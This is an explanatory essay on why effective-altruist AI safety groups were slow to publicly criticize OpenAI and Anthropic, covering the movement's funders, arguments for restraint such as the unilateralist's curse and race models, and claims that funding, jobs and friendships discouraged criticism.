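# Why effective-altruist AI safety groups were slow to criticize OpenAI and Anthropic

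## The groups, the companies and the complaint

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways to do good. Many of them consider advanced AI one of the gravest dangers humanity faces, and donors close to the movement have funded research on that danger for more than a decade. The movement also has long-standing ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that train the most capable AI systems. Critics, many of them effective altruists, say that the groups closest to the movement were slow to criticize these companies in public because of these ties. Others defend the restraint as sound strategy, or doubt that the groups held back much.

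### The movement, its funder and its forums

EA began among philosophers at Oxford. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, trace it to 2009, when Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. The movement now has tens of thousands of followers in more than 70 countries, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Effective altruism in depth*. Its followers look for large, neglected problems that money or work can help solve, which led them to malaria nets, factory farming, pandemics and AI. By the Centre's figures, alignment, the problem of making AI systems further human values even when the systems match or surpass people, is neglected. A few thousand researchers work on it, compared with the hundreds of thousands of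 people, perhaps millions, who work on making the systems more powerful.

eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, explains that the Centre for Effective Altruism organizes conferences and supports local groups but does not direct the movement. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre, told AFP that AI safety gets the most emphasis at present but that global health and development has long received much more money. Because nobody directs EA, a claim like "EA kept quiet about OpenAI" is unclear unless the organization is named, and many of the candidates do not call themselves EA. The useful term is "EA-aligned organization", meaning a group that people from the movement funded, founded or largely staff, whether or not it uses the label. Examples include the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and the Center for Human-Compatible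 AI at Berkeley, which the AI researcher Stuart Russell founded with others whom EA had inspired.

Most of these groups have at some point looked to Open Philanthropy for money. It has been the largest funder of AI safety work, and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It started as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Good Ventures belongs to Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The foundation has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Open Philanthropy's staff investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures funds most of the grants they recommend. People often call this whole process "Open Phil funded it", though both parties have to agree. Coefficient Giving (2025) dates its first support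 for AI safety to 2015, and says it has helped the couple give over $4 billion across all causes.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, is older than EA. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and by July 2022 it had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It spent years working on the technical problem of alignment. MIRI now writes that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency", and that the field is not on track to solve alignment before the leading companies build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Its governance staff work on how to halt that development altogether, as MIRI (2025) explained in its fundraising appeal.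 Two of MIRI's best-known people, Yudkowsky and the communications staffer Rob Bensinger, are among the sharper critics of how EA talks about AI.

The argument takes place largely on two websites, the EA Forum and LessWrong. The Centre for Effective Altruism builds and moderates the EA Forum. LessWrong is the main meeting place of the rationality community, which overlaps heavily with EA and whose members study how to think more accurately. According to the EA Forum's short history, activity on LessWrong had declined sharply by 2015 but recovered after a full-time team relaunched the site in late 2017. That team took the name Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021, and LessWrong's *Lightcone Infrastructure* describes its mission as building infrastructure for people who help humanity's long-term future. On both sites people write quickly, often under a first name or a handle, and often about friends,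 employers or funders. Much of what anyone knows about private pressure on critics comes from such comments, each based on one person's account.

### The two companies

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and Anthropic makes Claude. Former OpenAI staff started Anthropic in 2021 with help and money from people in EA. Google DeepMind is a comparable company, but it plays a smaller part in the dispute.

Anthropic is hard to classify because of its ties to EA. eNCA reports that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, is known as a key figure in EA's early days but now keeps his distance from the movement. His sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. On a loose reading of the definition above, Anthropic would itself be an EA-aligned organization. But this report treats it as one of the companies, however many effective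 altruists it employs, because the complaint is about how watchdog groups dealt with the companies they were watching.

It employs many, and its rivals have too. Nolan and Forlini write that these employees are drawn by a belief that AI could greatly advance humanity and a fear that it could destroy humanity unless somebody finds a way to keep advanced systems obedient to human instructions and values. People who reason this way see a job on a company's safety team as a response to the danger, while critics see it as help for the people creating that danger.

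### What the complaint says

The complaint is that people who thought AI might kill everyone said little in public against the companies building it.

The complaint's force comes from the gap between what the groups believed and what they did. If a group had thought the danger remote, its quiet about OpenAI would need no explanation. The complaint is also narrower than it may sound. It alleges that the groups said little in public, so neither a single critical essay from 2021 nor private pleading refutes it. It does not allege that they denied or hid the danger of AI in general, which many of them talked about constantly.

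People have voiced the complaint in different tones. *Opinionated take on EA and AI Safety*, written by a student who had returned to the subject after seeing how well an AI model could write code, calls EA "far too friendly toward AGI labs". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things a person can.) The student asked why effective altruists were not shaming AI researchers in public every day, and why they were on friendly terms with Anthropic. *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs*, a LessWrong post, is calmer. It describes "a wide discrepancy" between how seriously the community takes safety and how leniently it treats the labs. The post suggests this may be because the two groups mix socially and because people who work at the labs have a reputation for being competent and well-meaning.

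Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts raised a related point in December 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT. People who fear that someone will build a machine that annihilates humanity can try to build a safer one first, or they can try to stop anyone from building the dangerous one. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) thought the second option obvious enough to deserve at least some consideration, and observed that people worried about AI had seldom given it any. Her complaint was more about strategy than silence, but the two are related because a group that has never considered stopping a company has less reason to criticize it.

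### Warning of a risk and criticizing a company

Most of the confusion in the debate comes from treating "AI could kill us all" and "OpenAI is doing something wrong" as the same kind of statement. A group can spend years warning about the dangers of AI without criticizing OpenAI.

In its introduction to the movement, the Centre for Effective Altruism warns that people could lose control of AI systems and end up with as little say over their future as chimpanzees have over theirs. It adds that the leading labs aim to build AI that equals or beats human beings at every task. It names DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic only once, as companies where people in the movement helped to start alignment teams. A reader can work out from these passages that the companies with the safety teams are also the ones pursuing the dangerous goal, but the Centre does not say so. Nobody would expect a denunciation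 in a twelve-minute introduction that also covers bednets and caged hens, and the omission is no evidence of a motive. The critics object to the same omission being repeated for years, including in places where a reader might have expected more.

A commenter on Akash's EA Forum post *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* argued that effective altruists should set aside their "all-too-close ties to the AI industry" and admit what their own warning implies. If AGI is an existential risk, the commenter reasoned, then OpenAI, DeepMind and any other company that fails to take the risk seriously are the real existential risks, and people should treat them that way. But someone can believe that AI is extremely dangerous and also that a particular company makes the outcome slightly better, perhaps because a more careless rival would otherwise take its place. Whether or not that belief is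 right, a person who holds it can warn about AI without being hypocritical about Anthropic.

The distinction also explains how opponents can accuse EA of both too little criticism and too much alarm. In 2026, officials in the Trump administration were attacking it for too much alarm. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", as Nolan and Forlini report, and David Sacks, an adviser to the president, placed organizations with EA ties in a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants tougher regulation. Both accusations could be right about the facts, since the officials are talking about the movement's warnings and the other critics about companies.

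### Kinds of criticism

"Criticism" is also a broad term. The mildest kind concerns a single practice, such as how a company tests a model before release or a clause in its employment contracts. The company could change the practice quickly, and the critic may admire everything else about the company.

A charge that a company broke a promise is more serious and often easier to settle. The critic has to show what the company promised and what it did. People can then judge whether the two match, even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

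Criticism of a company's leadership concerns whether the people in charge are honest and fit to hold their power. The EA Forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* is an example. It discusses a Wired article in which Daniela Amodei said of effective altruism, "I don't identify with that terminology", and Amanda Askell, an early employee, said it was not a theme of the organization. Amodei is married to Karnofsky, and Askell was formerly married to MacAskill. The post objects that these remarks were not candid, an objection that does not depend on whether Anthropic's models are safe.

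Critics can also object to a company's existence and say it should stop. MIRI's position implies this about every company trying to build superintelligence, although a call for a general halt doesn't single out any of them. It becomes criticism of a company in the full sense when the speaker names Anthropic or OpenAI and says it should stop this work.

People who argue about whether these groups criticized the companies often count different things as criticism, so they can disagree without either side lying. If a group publishes forty pages on the flaws in a company's safety policy, it will consider that detailed criticism. A reader who thinks the company should not exist may see the same pages as free consulting and keep saying that the group has been silent.

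An organization criticizes a company when it publishes criticism under its own name or when its head speaks on its behalf, but not when an employee posts a personal opinion. Bensinger, who works in communications at MIRI, has publicly attacked both Anthropic and Open Philanthropy's entanglement with it. He writes on his forum profile that his posts give his own views "and not necessarily my employer’s", though he adds that he and his employer agree about a great deal. His attacks are therefore his own, and MIRI's position has to be judged from what MIRI publishes.

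The same difficulty arises at the funder. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance at Open Philanthropy and posts as lukeprog, described his view of the danger from superintelligence in *lukeprog's Quick takes* as personal, because "no single institutional view exists". When readers doubted that people in Open Philanthropy's orbit ever criticized the frontier companies, he posted a list of examples that a colleague had collected from staff and grantees. He corrected the list because two of the people on it were journalists at Future Perfect, which Open Philanthropy had never funded. Critical remarks by staff, even if listed accurately, are good evidence that an employer tolerates them, but they don't show that it was willing to criticize the companies in its own name. A company facing criticism can also dismiss an individual's post more easily than a report published by an institution.

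Finally, much criticism never reaches the public. It happens in phone calls, comments on draft policies, dinners and board meetings, and people from EA held seats on OpenAI's board for a time. Muehlhauser credits most of the concrete progress on the worst AI risks, including the companies' own safety policies, to dozens of people who worked for years mostly out of sight. A group that pressed OpenAI hard in private could agree with every word of the complaint and still feel it had done its duty. Outsiders can hardly check whether a group did this, because the people who know what was said are the ones whose conduct is in question.

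## The case for restraint toward AI companies

Someone who thought AI might end the world could still have honest reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten many effective altruists and rationalists read, set out these reasons in 2022 in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*. Readers of his AI safety posts kept asking why the movement wasn't fighting the companies, and he thought it was a great question.

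Scott Alexander began by admitting that the relationship between AI companies and safety advocates looked strange. He compared it to a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Shell did fossil fuel capabilities, Greenpeace and the Sierra Club did fossil fuel safety, and everybody went to the same parties. In that world, he wrote, Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. AI already worked like this, in his view. Two of the biggest safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI, and people worried about AI had helped to found both companies and Anthropic. The hostility he had in mind was mild and legal, such as glaring a little at a friend who took a job making AI more capable, or agitating for regulation.

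Alexander found the argument for turning on the companies "pretty slim, actually". He objected when some people then cited him as an opponent of slowing AI. In September 2022 he wrote that he had meant *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* as an overview of opinions more than a strong defense of one side. In *Open Thread 268*, in March 2023, he asked readers to stop treating him as an authority against slowing AI, and added "I'm not against it". Both disclaimers are about slowing AI in general, rather than the narrower question of turning against the companies, on which he had taken a side.

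### Shame, rivals and favors

Alexander first argues that a campaign in the style of climate activism would most harm the companies that cared what the campaigners thought. In 2022 he took these to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had made safety part of their culture and listened to the movement's arguments. Their leaders might relent, or their employees might grumble and quit. Facebook would carry on as before, since Mark Zuckerberg had called warnings about existential risk irresponsible. This step of the argument requires only that the three companies be better than the next in line.

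If the careful companies slowed down, the lead would pass to those just behind them. Alexander asked whether readers would rather OpenAI got superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044, or China in 2048. He acknowledged that he had made up the dates for OpenAI and Facebook, and that the real ones might be 2030 and 2060. The size of the gap matters a great deal, because thirty extra years might bring a revolution in alignment, while four might bring very little. He also assumed that a careful company would act differently from its rivals as it neared superintelligence, and that OpenAI would probably try whatever half-baked alignment methods researchers had by then, even if this took extra time and money. If no such methods existed, it would matter much less who was in front.

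People who disliked the companies also doubted that persuading one or two of them to back off would be enough. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022, in a passage that Grace quotes, that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

Alexander also argued that the movement would lose a lot by turning hostile. The companies funded safety teams that did good work, and gave those teams the latest models to study. Most AI researchers, who worked in universities or on open-source projects, were neutral or mildly positive about safety. If the movement did all it could to stop their field, they might come to see it the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists, and fewer of them would switch to safety research. The companies might also agree to stopgaps. Alexander knew of a team that wanted them to adopt a common policy on publishing dangerous results,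 and the companies were listening. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, sometimes said he might slow down when superintelligence was close.

The case for restraint is strongest when the alternative is declaring war on the companies, which is how Alexander framed it. It is much weaker when the alternative is reporting that a company broke a promise, or objecting to one clause in an employment contract. A company that cut off outside researchers' access to its models over such a small complaint would be showing that it took safety less seriously than the argument assumes. Restraint toward the companies also did not mean giving up on slowing AI. Alexander imagined rules that would let only three big companies research AGI, and only slowly, which those companies might welcome because the rules would crush their competitors.

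Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, had signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), he supported the idea of a negotiated pause on superintelligence but also asked for "less vilification of OpenAI". He believed the company had, on balance, reduced the risk of extinction.

### Public argument or private meetings

By 2021, Yudkowsky had already written on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had destroyed an emerging spirit of cooperation in AI and done more harm than anything else its founders would ever do. That year, a LessWrong user started a thread, *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, and asked, among other things, whether people should debate such a sensitive question in public.

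Lincoln Quirk voted no, writing that a forum debate would have no effect on whatever was happening but could start a culture war. A longer comment on the same side gave several reasons. The people arguing on the forum didn't know OpenAI's incentives or plans, so anything they proposed would probably be useless to it. Many OpenAI employees came out of the community and would be hurt to hear that their friends were plotting against them, especially if they thought those friends had their facts wrong. The company had already been through a lot of bad press, and its managers had probably learned to tell staff to ignore critics. Employees with doubts might leave, and those who remained would be more committed and less inclined to listen. Hearing a bad argument also makes people harder to persuade with a better version of it.

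The commenter preferred one-on-one meetings. At the commenter's company, people sent private messages about a sensitive matter until one person was clearly responsible for it, and that person then had the necessary conversations. The commenter wasn't sure whether this could work between LessWrong and OpenAI.

Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality in Berkeley, had once taken a similar view. She had acted as if a "benevolent conspiracy" worked out which conversations would help or hurt AI politics, and as if its work mattered more than ordinary readers knowing what was going on. By 2021 she believed in it less. She also thought people needed to reason in public because they had no private forum that spanned organizations and kept a record of past discussion, as a comment thread does. She agreed with Quirk about the danger of a culture war, but she wanted to keep thinking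 in public while trying unusually hard not to judge arguments by which side they helped.

Alexander's experience a year later supports her doubts. When he asked people in AI policy what the plan was, they said somebody else was probably working on it, or "Maybe the plan is a secret." Keeping quiet to avoid upsetting a plan achieves nothing if nobody has made one.

Someone who had worked at OpenAI for more than five years joined the thread and agreed most with Salamon. This employee wanted such conversations to happen in public, despite having felt "deeply uncomfortable and anxious" about them countless times and having watched newer colleagues feel the same way. This is one person's account, and it isn't evidence of how OpenAI's management would have reacted. It supports the claim that criticism hurts, although the discomfort hadn't stopped this insider from listening.

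Another reader disagreed that a forum debate would change nothing, arguing that many people who cared about alignment read LessWrong and that what they read there might change their relationship with OpenAI. I think this is the most damaging reply to Quirk, because critics often write to persuade the people a company hopes to hire rather than the company itself.

One participant asked whether there was any reason to avoid debating OpenAI's impact that wouldn't apply equally to Microsoft or the European Union. The user who had started the thread replied that debating OpenAI might be more likely to insult individuals who mattered, but said they didn't really know. If so, people were holding back on OpenAI because they knew the people there.

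Some people had criticized OpenAI openly. The post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* described the company's history as a case of donors giving money to people they trusted to solve a problem, and the money making the problem worse. Its writer expected to learn more after publishing and perhaps change position, but published anyway because they believed this process should happen in public.

### The unilateralist's curse

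The most formal argument for holding back comes from the philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016). *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* considers situations in which any one of several people can do something that affects everybody. In one example, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon everyone knows.

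Nobody in the example is selfish, but each person estimates the value of the action with some error, and the person with the highest estimate decides for everyone. If the action is harmful and each of N people has an independent chance p of thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Bostrom and colleagues worked through a case in which the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16 percent chance of thinking the action beneficial, and with four people the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half.

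Suppose ten groups are each deciding whether to publicly attack an AI company. The attack would do harm, but each group has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. The chance that at least one group attacks is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent, even though each group is unlikely to be wrong. A group that understands this has a reason to distrust its own urge to speak, especially when its peers have looked at the same facts and kept quiet.

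But Bostrom and colleagues pointed out that the opposite error can occur when any one member of a group can block an initiative. In their example from Norse mythology, the goddess of the underworld promised to release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused, so he stayed there. Suppose that a public attack would do good, that each of the ten groups has an 80 percent chance of seeing this, and that nobody speaks unless all ten agree. The chance that anyone speaks is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent.

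The results differ so much mainly because the rules for deciding differ. With the same groups and the same odds of error, three rules give these chances that somebody speaks:

| Rule | When speaking is harmful | When speaking is right |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group may speak | 65% | over 99.9% |
| At least six of the ten must agree | about 0.01% | 97% |
| All ten must agree | almost 0% | 11% |

No group formally held a veto over the others, but a habit of waiting until no respected peer objects has much the same effect, even if nobody announces it. A majority vote does well in both columns, and Bostrom and colleagues proposed it as one remedy. The groups would need somewhere to vote, or at least to compare views, and Salamon complained that no such private forum existed.

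All these figures also assume that the groups make their mistakes independently. Groups that share a funder, go to the same conferences and read the same two websites will tend to be wrong together. If their judgments matched perfectly, the chance of a harmful attack would fall from 65 percent to 10, and the chance of useful speech under the unanimity rule would rise from 11 percent to 80. So the curse is weaker in a close-knit movement than among ten independent groups. The silence of the other nine is also weaker evidence, since their nine judgments may amount to little more than one.

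Criticism fits the model badly in other ways. Bostrom and colleagues assumed that an action has the same value whoever takes it, but an attack by a company's largest donor would have a very different effect from one by an anonymous commenter. They noted that the problem is worse when an action cannot be undone. A critic can correct a mistaken post, but perhaps cannot undo the resentment it causes.

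Bostrom and colleagues suggested a norm of moral deference for people who still disagree after talking, with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". This is sensible advice for a nation thinking of spraying sulfates into the atmosphere. It works less well when the action is speech, because dissenters keep their view to themselves and the others never learn how many people disagree.

Bostrom and colleagues conceded that the historical record doesn't clearly favor conformity. Their example was Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most of his peers with access to the documents presumably thought that leaking them would do no good, so if he had deferred to them, he would have kept quiet. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues also noted that people may remember the mavericks who were right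 and forget the rest, and that Ellsberg could have imagined a wider vote that included outsiders. But they accepted that if a group is already biased against acting alone, conformity makes this bias worse. Anyone who uses the curse to defend the groups' reticence about AI companies therefore has to show that money, jobs and friendship weren't already keeping the groups too quiet.

### Grace's reply

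Grace first answered Alexander in a 2022 interview, *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, and then at length that December. She defended efforts to slow AI, in which she included negotiation, regulation, agreements among researchers and "public reproof" of the people advancing it. She had no strong view on whether to attempt any of them.

Grace disliked the language of betrayal. Alexander had asked whether the movement should keep cooperating with the companies or defect, and she replied that AI researchers have no moral right to endanger the world. In her view, the supposed cooperation was safety advocates being afraid to state their own interests while the companies went ahead. The companies might well react badly to pressure, but she thought people should describe that risk as "we might get punished," without implying that pressuring them was dishonorable. She also doubted that all researchers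 would take offense. In surveys of machine learning researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 5 to 10 percent, which gave many of them their own reasons to want caution.

Grace also asked who "we" were supposed to be. Even if the safety community needed to protect its friendships with the labs, many people outside it have a stake in whether AI kills them, and they could do the criticizing. This seems right to me. Alexander's argument might justify silence from a group with researchers inside OpenAI, but it gives no reason to discourage criticism from a group without such access.

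Her longest objection was to the idea of a race. In an ordinary arms race between two players, building weapons costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten. Grace then added a chance that building destroys everything, which costs each player ten. The payoffs to one player are:

| Chance that building destroys everything | Only you build | Both build | Only your rival builds | Nobody builds |
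|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +9 | −1 | −10 | 0 |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 | 0 |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |

If building an AI system has no chance of causing disaster, a developer does better by building it, whatever its rival does. If disaster is certain, the developer does better by refraining, and having a rival is no reason to race. If the chance is 50 percent, its best move is to do what its rival does, so if each can convince the other that it will wait, both should wait.

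Grace made up these stakes for illustration, and they treat extinction as no worse than losing to a rival. On these stakes, building alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of disaster passes 45 percent. That is far above the surveyed researchers' estimate, so someone who believed the estimate would still be in an arms race. If extinction instead counts as a loss of a hundred units, the threshold falls to about 8 percent. People who agreed about the danger could therefore disagree about racing because they valued the outcomes differently.

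In a more elaborate model, the players divide their effort between safety and speed. Grace used it to show that putting everything into safety can be the best choice even in a case that seems to clearly favor racing. In her example, AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, the rival puts everything into speed, and the rival might handle victory worse than you would. Putting everything into safety cuts your chance of winning from 50 percent to zero, but half the benefit of your safety work reaches the rival, and a fairly safe victory for the rival is better than an unsafe one for you. Grace didn't think these models were very good, but they were enough to support her point that the answer isn't obvious and that people had settled on "we must not fall behind" without working it out.

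### The premises in 2026

In late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which owns DeepMind, still build the strongest public models, ahead of Facebook and Salesforce. This doesn't confirm that critics' restraint kept the careful companies in the lead, because critics didn't shame them into slowing down and nobody knows who would have taken their place if they had.

Alexander has since weakened his premise about China. In late 2025, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he estimated that the United States had ten times China's computing power, which he thought gave it a lead of one or two years. The best openly released Chinese models now trail the American leaders by months, so the gap is narrower than his figure for chips suggested. But his main point was that the safety laws then under discussion would cost little. They would make the largest companies publish safety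 policies, test their models for dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers. He estimated that the tests would cost $25 million, compared with $25 billion to $75 billion to train a single future model. People at the labs told him that delay and complexity might bring the total to 1 percent of training costs, and he allowed another 1 percent for a later round of laws. Together, these would reduce a tenfold lead in computing power to about 9.8 times.

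Demands that small cannot give China control of the future, so fear of China is a poor reason not to make them. It is still a reason to worry about the US halting AI development without China. But even Pause AI, the most extreme group Alexander discussed, mainly wants an international treaty that China would sign.

He has also questioned whether "race" is the right word. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he observed that nobody won the electricity race in a way that mattered for long. Thomas Edison got rich, and today every developed country has electricity. That should reassure people who expect AI to be about as important as electricity, but it is less reassuring for those who expect superintelligence.

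The premise about safety teams was already in doubt before Alexander wrote it down. A commenter in the 2021 thread remarked that OpenAI had once had some great safety researchers and that most of them had quit. Relations between the company and the movement were still warm then, but that hadn't kept the researchers at OpenAI. After OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove its chief executive in 2023, people argued about whether 80,000 Hours should keep advertising jobs there. In *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board*, one commenter saw almost no chance that OpenAI had even one role in which any qualified person would advance safety faster than capabilities. 80,000 Hours still thought some of the roles could be very strong. People disagree about how much the remaining teams and private talks achieved.

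The rest of the argument depends on the claim that these companies cared more about safety than their rivals did. Alexander doubted that this would last. In 2022 he wrote that well-informed people already disagreed about whether Anthropic had become the kind of company it was founded to guard against, and that if it hadn't, it probably would eventually. If he was right, groups that hold back criticism because a company is careful have to keep checking that it still is, and say so publicly when it isn't.

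## The case that money, jobs and friendship kept groups quiet

A group can keep checking on a company only if it is free to publish bad news. Some critics say that many groups lost this freedom because they depended on people close to the companies. This is usually called capture, meaning that a watchdog comes to serve those it watches, whether or not anyone intends it. One forum commenter suggested that AI companies had "co-opted" the more optimistic people worried about AI and "cowed the rest". This surprised a doctoral student in philosophy, who had assumed that people seldom discussed slowing AI down because the idea was so clearly unrealistic, and had never imagined that anyone felt pressure to keep quiet about it.

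### The LessWrong thread

Critics of Open Philanthropy made the argument at length in a LessWrong thread during the 2024 US presidential campaign. According to the opening post, people can't trust the funder to do a good job on AI safety. Its writer complained that Open Philanthropy was reluctant to do anything to stop the companies, or to pay others to try. The writer also pointed to Open Philanthropy staff's connections at Anthropic and Moskovitz's investment in the company, and repeated the economist Bryan Caplan's claim that friendship is often a bigger conflict of interest than money. A person with a conflict of interest has a personal reason to judge or act differently than their role requires, but may still behave perfectly well.

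Other commenters thought "friends" was an understatement, because Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei. He had also shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who were then OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, replied that the problem was much broader. By his account, Open Philanthropy avoided anyone who might embarrass it, say something strange in public, annoy its possible allies or strain Moskovitz's relationships. He wrote that it would never ask grantees to meet these conditions, because asking could cause a scandal. Instead, grantees who weren't "the kind of person who gets the hint" would get less and less money.

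Habryka's reply supports only part of the opening post. He blamed fear of bad publicity and Moskovitz's politics more than ties to AI companies, and he thought the funder's caution did more harm in other areas than it did to criticism of the companies. He described his reply as speculation about people who might be hiding what they had done, though he was confident of the broad trend. His own organization had lost Open Philanthropy's support, which gave him inside knowledge and a grievance. Another participant recalled that he had once given a 20 to 25 percent probability to a theory of conspiratorial behavior that turned out to be false, and Habryka agreed that it was mostly wrong. But someone who raised this kind of error also thought Habryka had been too trusting more often than too suspicious.

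Another commenter minded the political maneuvering less than Habryka did but was still disappointed. They described a circle that strongly emphasized "checking-in" with others before saying or doing anything, and that criticized action much more readily than inaction. They had also seen Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain several attempts to explain AI risks to policymakers in plain terms. They expected Open Philanthropy to answer that the people making these attempts were too inexperienced and could do harm. They accepted that the choice was hard, because people who understood the arguments about AGI often knew little about policy, and they thought the blocking had become less severe over time.

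Their example was the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published in 2023. They suspected it would never have appeared if Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, had been deeply involved in Open Philanthropy's circle, because he would have had to defend the idea in a document of ten pages or more. This is a guess, and the statement criticized no company, but the example shows how a habit of consulting others can stop people from speaking even when nobody has forbidden it.

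Checking in with others is also roughly what Bostrom and colleagues recommend to people facing the unilateralist's curse. But when one of the people consulted pays most of the salaries, that person's doubts will count for more than anyone else's.

### Four mechanisms

The commenters tended not to distinguish between explicit pressure, self-censorship, the selection of agreeable people, and sincere changes of belief, although each would leave different evidence.

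Explicit pressure means that someone with power over a group tells it to keep quiet. It might leave evidence such as an email, a condition in a grant agreement or a witness who can say who told them what. Two accounts in the thread come close to describing such pressure: the report of blocked attempts to talk to policymakers, and Habryka's statement that several Open Philanthropy staff members had confirmed to him that an organization doing any work in certain areas could lose funding for everything else it did. Neither account is about criticizing OpenAI or Anthropic, and each relies on one person's word.

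People self-censor when they withhold a view for fear of the consequences, without being told to. Evidence of this would include drafts that grew milder before publication, or anonymous posts that were harsher than signed ones. The opening post's writer offered a small piece of evidence, reporting that they stayed off LessWrong for three days after posting because they were anxious that people would be angry. They had almost not posted, and had given the post only about a 25 percent chance of being valuable. They published it because many others might agree but be too afraid of the social consequences to say so. The writer feared other readers' reactions, though, and didn't mention a fear of losing a grant.

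A commenter who posts as Raemon described how this might slow a whole community down. In Raemon's account, nobody could tell from outside how suspicious to be of Open Philanthropy, and trying to work it out was exhausting. Those who kept raising concerns mostly had some taste for conflict, so others pushed back on them for being too combative. Raemon guessed that facts might therefore take an extra one to three years to become common knowledge. If so, a movement could be slow to criticize a company even though some of its members had spoken up early.

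Career hopes can discourage criticism, as grants can. The student who called EA too friendly toward AGI labs also suspected that many safety advocates quietly hoped to work at one and would not denounce a future employer. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Universities can't match that, so many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best systems. Researchers who believe this have only a handful of possible employers and a strong reason not to offend any of them. One participant in the LessWrong thread thought people greatly overrated this kind of access, since researchers could do much of the work on smaller models or by prompting existing ones.

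Funders can produce a quiet field by selecting diplomatic groups, even if nobody holds back an opinion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups apply for money, half of them blunt about the companies and half diplomatic. The funder supports 10 percent of the blunt groups and 60 percent of the diplomatic ones, which gives it 5 blunt grantees and 30 diplomatic ones. Blunt groups then make up 14 percent of the funded groups and 69 percent of the rejected ones. No group has changed its tone, but an observer who saw that funded groups criticize less might conclude that the money had silenced them. To show that selection explains the difference, an investigator would need both the failed and the successful applications, and some idea of how the applicants talked before they applied.

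Friendship and employment can also change what people sincerely believe. Someone who eats dinner with Anthropic's staff every week may come to think them careful and honest, and then judge their company kindly. The commenter who described the "checking-in" similarly argued that Open Philanthropy steered so many people toward testing models for dangerous abilities, and toward safety policies that the companies write for themselves, largely because of a bias toward trusting the labs.

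This mechanism is the hardest to demonstrate, because a job that brings new friends also brings new information. An EA Forum commenter wrote that they became more optimistic about alignment as they did more technical work and used Claude more. If an Anthropic employee reported the same change, nobody could easily tell how much came from the work and how much from liking their colleagues. It would help to know whether people who learned the same facts without making the same friends also became more optimistic.

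### The price of speaking

Groups could censor themselves without anyone ordering it or acting in bad faith. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a group gets 60 percent of its $2 million budget from one funder, and its director sees a 5 percent chance that publicly criticizing an AI company would end the grant. The expected loss is 5 percent of 60 percent, or 3 percent of the budget, which is $60,000. The group bears this loss alone, while everyone shares the benefit of a more careful company. Each group would therefore prefer that another group do the criticizing, and if they all think this way, none of them does it.

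The 5 percent is only the director's guess. The funder may not intend to punish anyone, but the director will keep quiet as long as the guess seems reasonable. A funder that kept supporting its grantees after they criticized the companies would have a good answer to the charge of explicit pressure, but that record would not show that nobody was afraid. Muehlhauser's list of critical staff and grantees is an answer of this kind.

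The expected loss of 3 percent understates the risk because it covers only one critical report, and a watchdog has to criticize more than once. If each of ten reports carries a separate 5 percent risk of losing the grant, the chance of losing it at some point is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. The director also has a payroll to meet, and a group that suddenly loses 60 percent of its income may have to close.

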